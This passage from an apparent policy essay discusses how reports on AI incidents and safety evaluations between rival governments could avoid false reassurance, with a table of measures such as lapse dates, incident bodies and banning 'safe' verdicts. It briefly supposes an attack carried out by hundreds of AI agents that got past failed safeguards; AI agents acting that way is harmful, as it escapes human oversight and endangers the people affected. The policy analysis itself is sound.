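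A report of an attack by hundreds of AI agents may also spur a rival, because it shows what those agents can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection edited for Perry World House, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's technology, even if those beliefs are wrong. Fear that a rival is close to a decisive advantage could lead to a preventive attack. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities is the greater danger, which is a reason to publish. A report could describe the failed safeguards in detail and the agents' abilities only in outline, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge how serious the incident was.

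Qualifications are easy to add, but people may ignore them. The drivers in Nilsson's simulator knew what their cruise control couldn't do and relied on it anyway. If every report carries the same page of caveats, officials will learn to skip it. Starting a report with a few omissions that could change a decision would probably do more good than putting a complete list at the back.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

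| Measure | Best evidence or precedent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the remaining risk | Research on how patients understand test results | Trials with officials |
| A lapse date | OpenAI's six-month reviews | Proof that it changes decisions |
| Common terms and graded responses | Glossaries from unofficial talks | Use by the two governments |
| Routine incident reports | Aviation; talks between the two countries' armed forces | A test among a few secretive developers |
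| One step per pass | OpenAI's internal reviews | Any such agreement between rivals |
| No "safe" verdicts | British policy since 2023 | Evidence on how the public responds |
| Published dissent | The *Challenger* case | Comparison with similar decisions |

Most of these precedents show that a measure is workable, not that it prevents false reassurance. The evidence is strongest for the measures on wording, because researchers have directly tested what people understand, though in patients rather than officials. The case for lapse dates, one step per pass and a ban on "safe" verdicts rests mainly on reasoning.

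Godek and Elmgren base their incident body partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An incident body with the same design could stop meeting when the two sides most needed it, and the same breakdown could suspend joint tests. A lapse date would help because the last good result would expire even if the two sides were no longer meeting to withdraw it.
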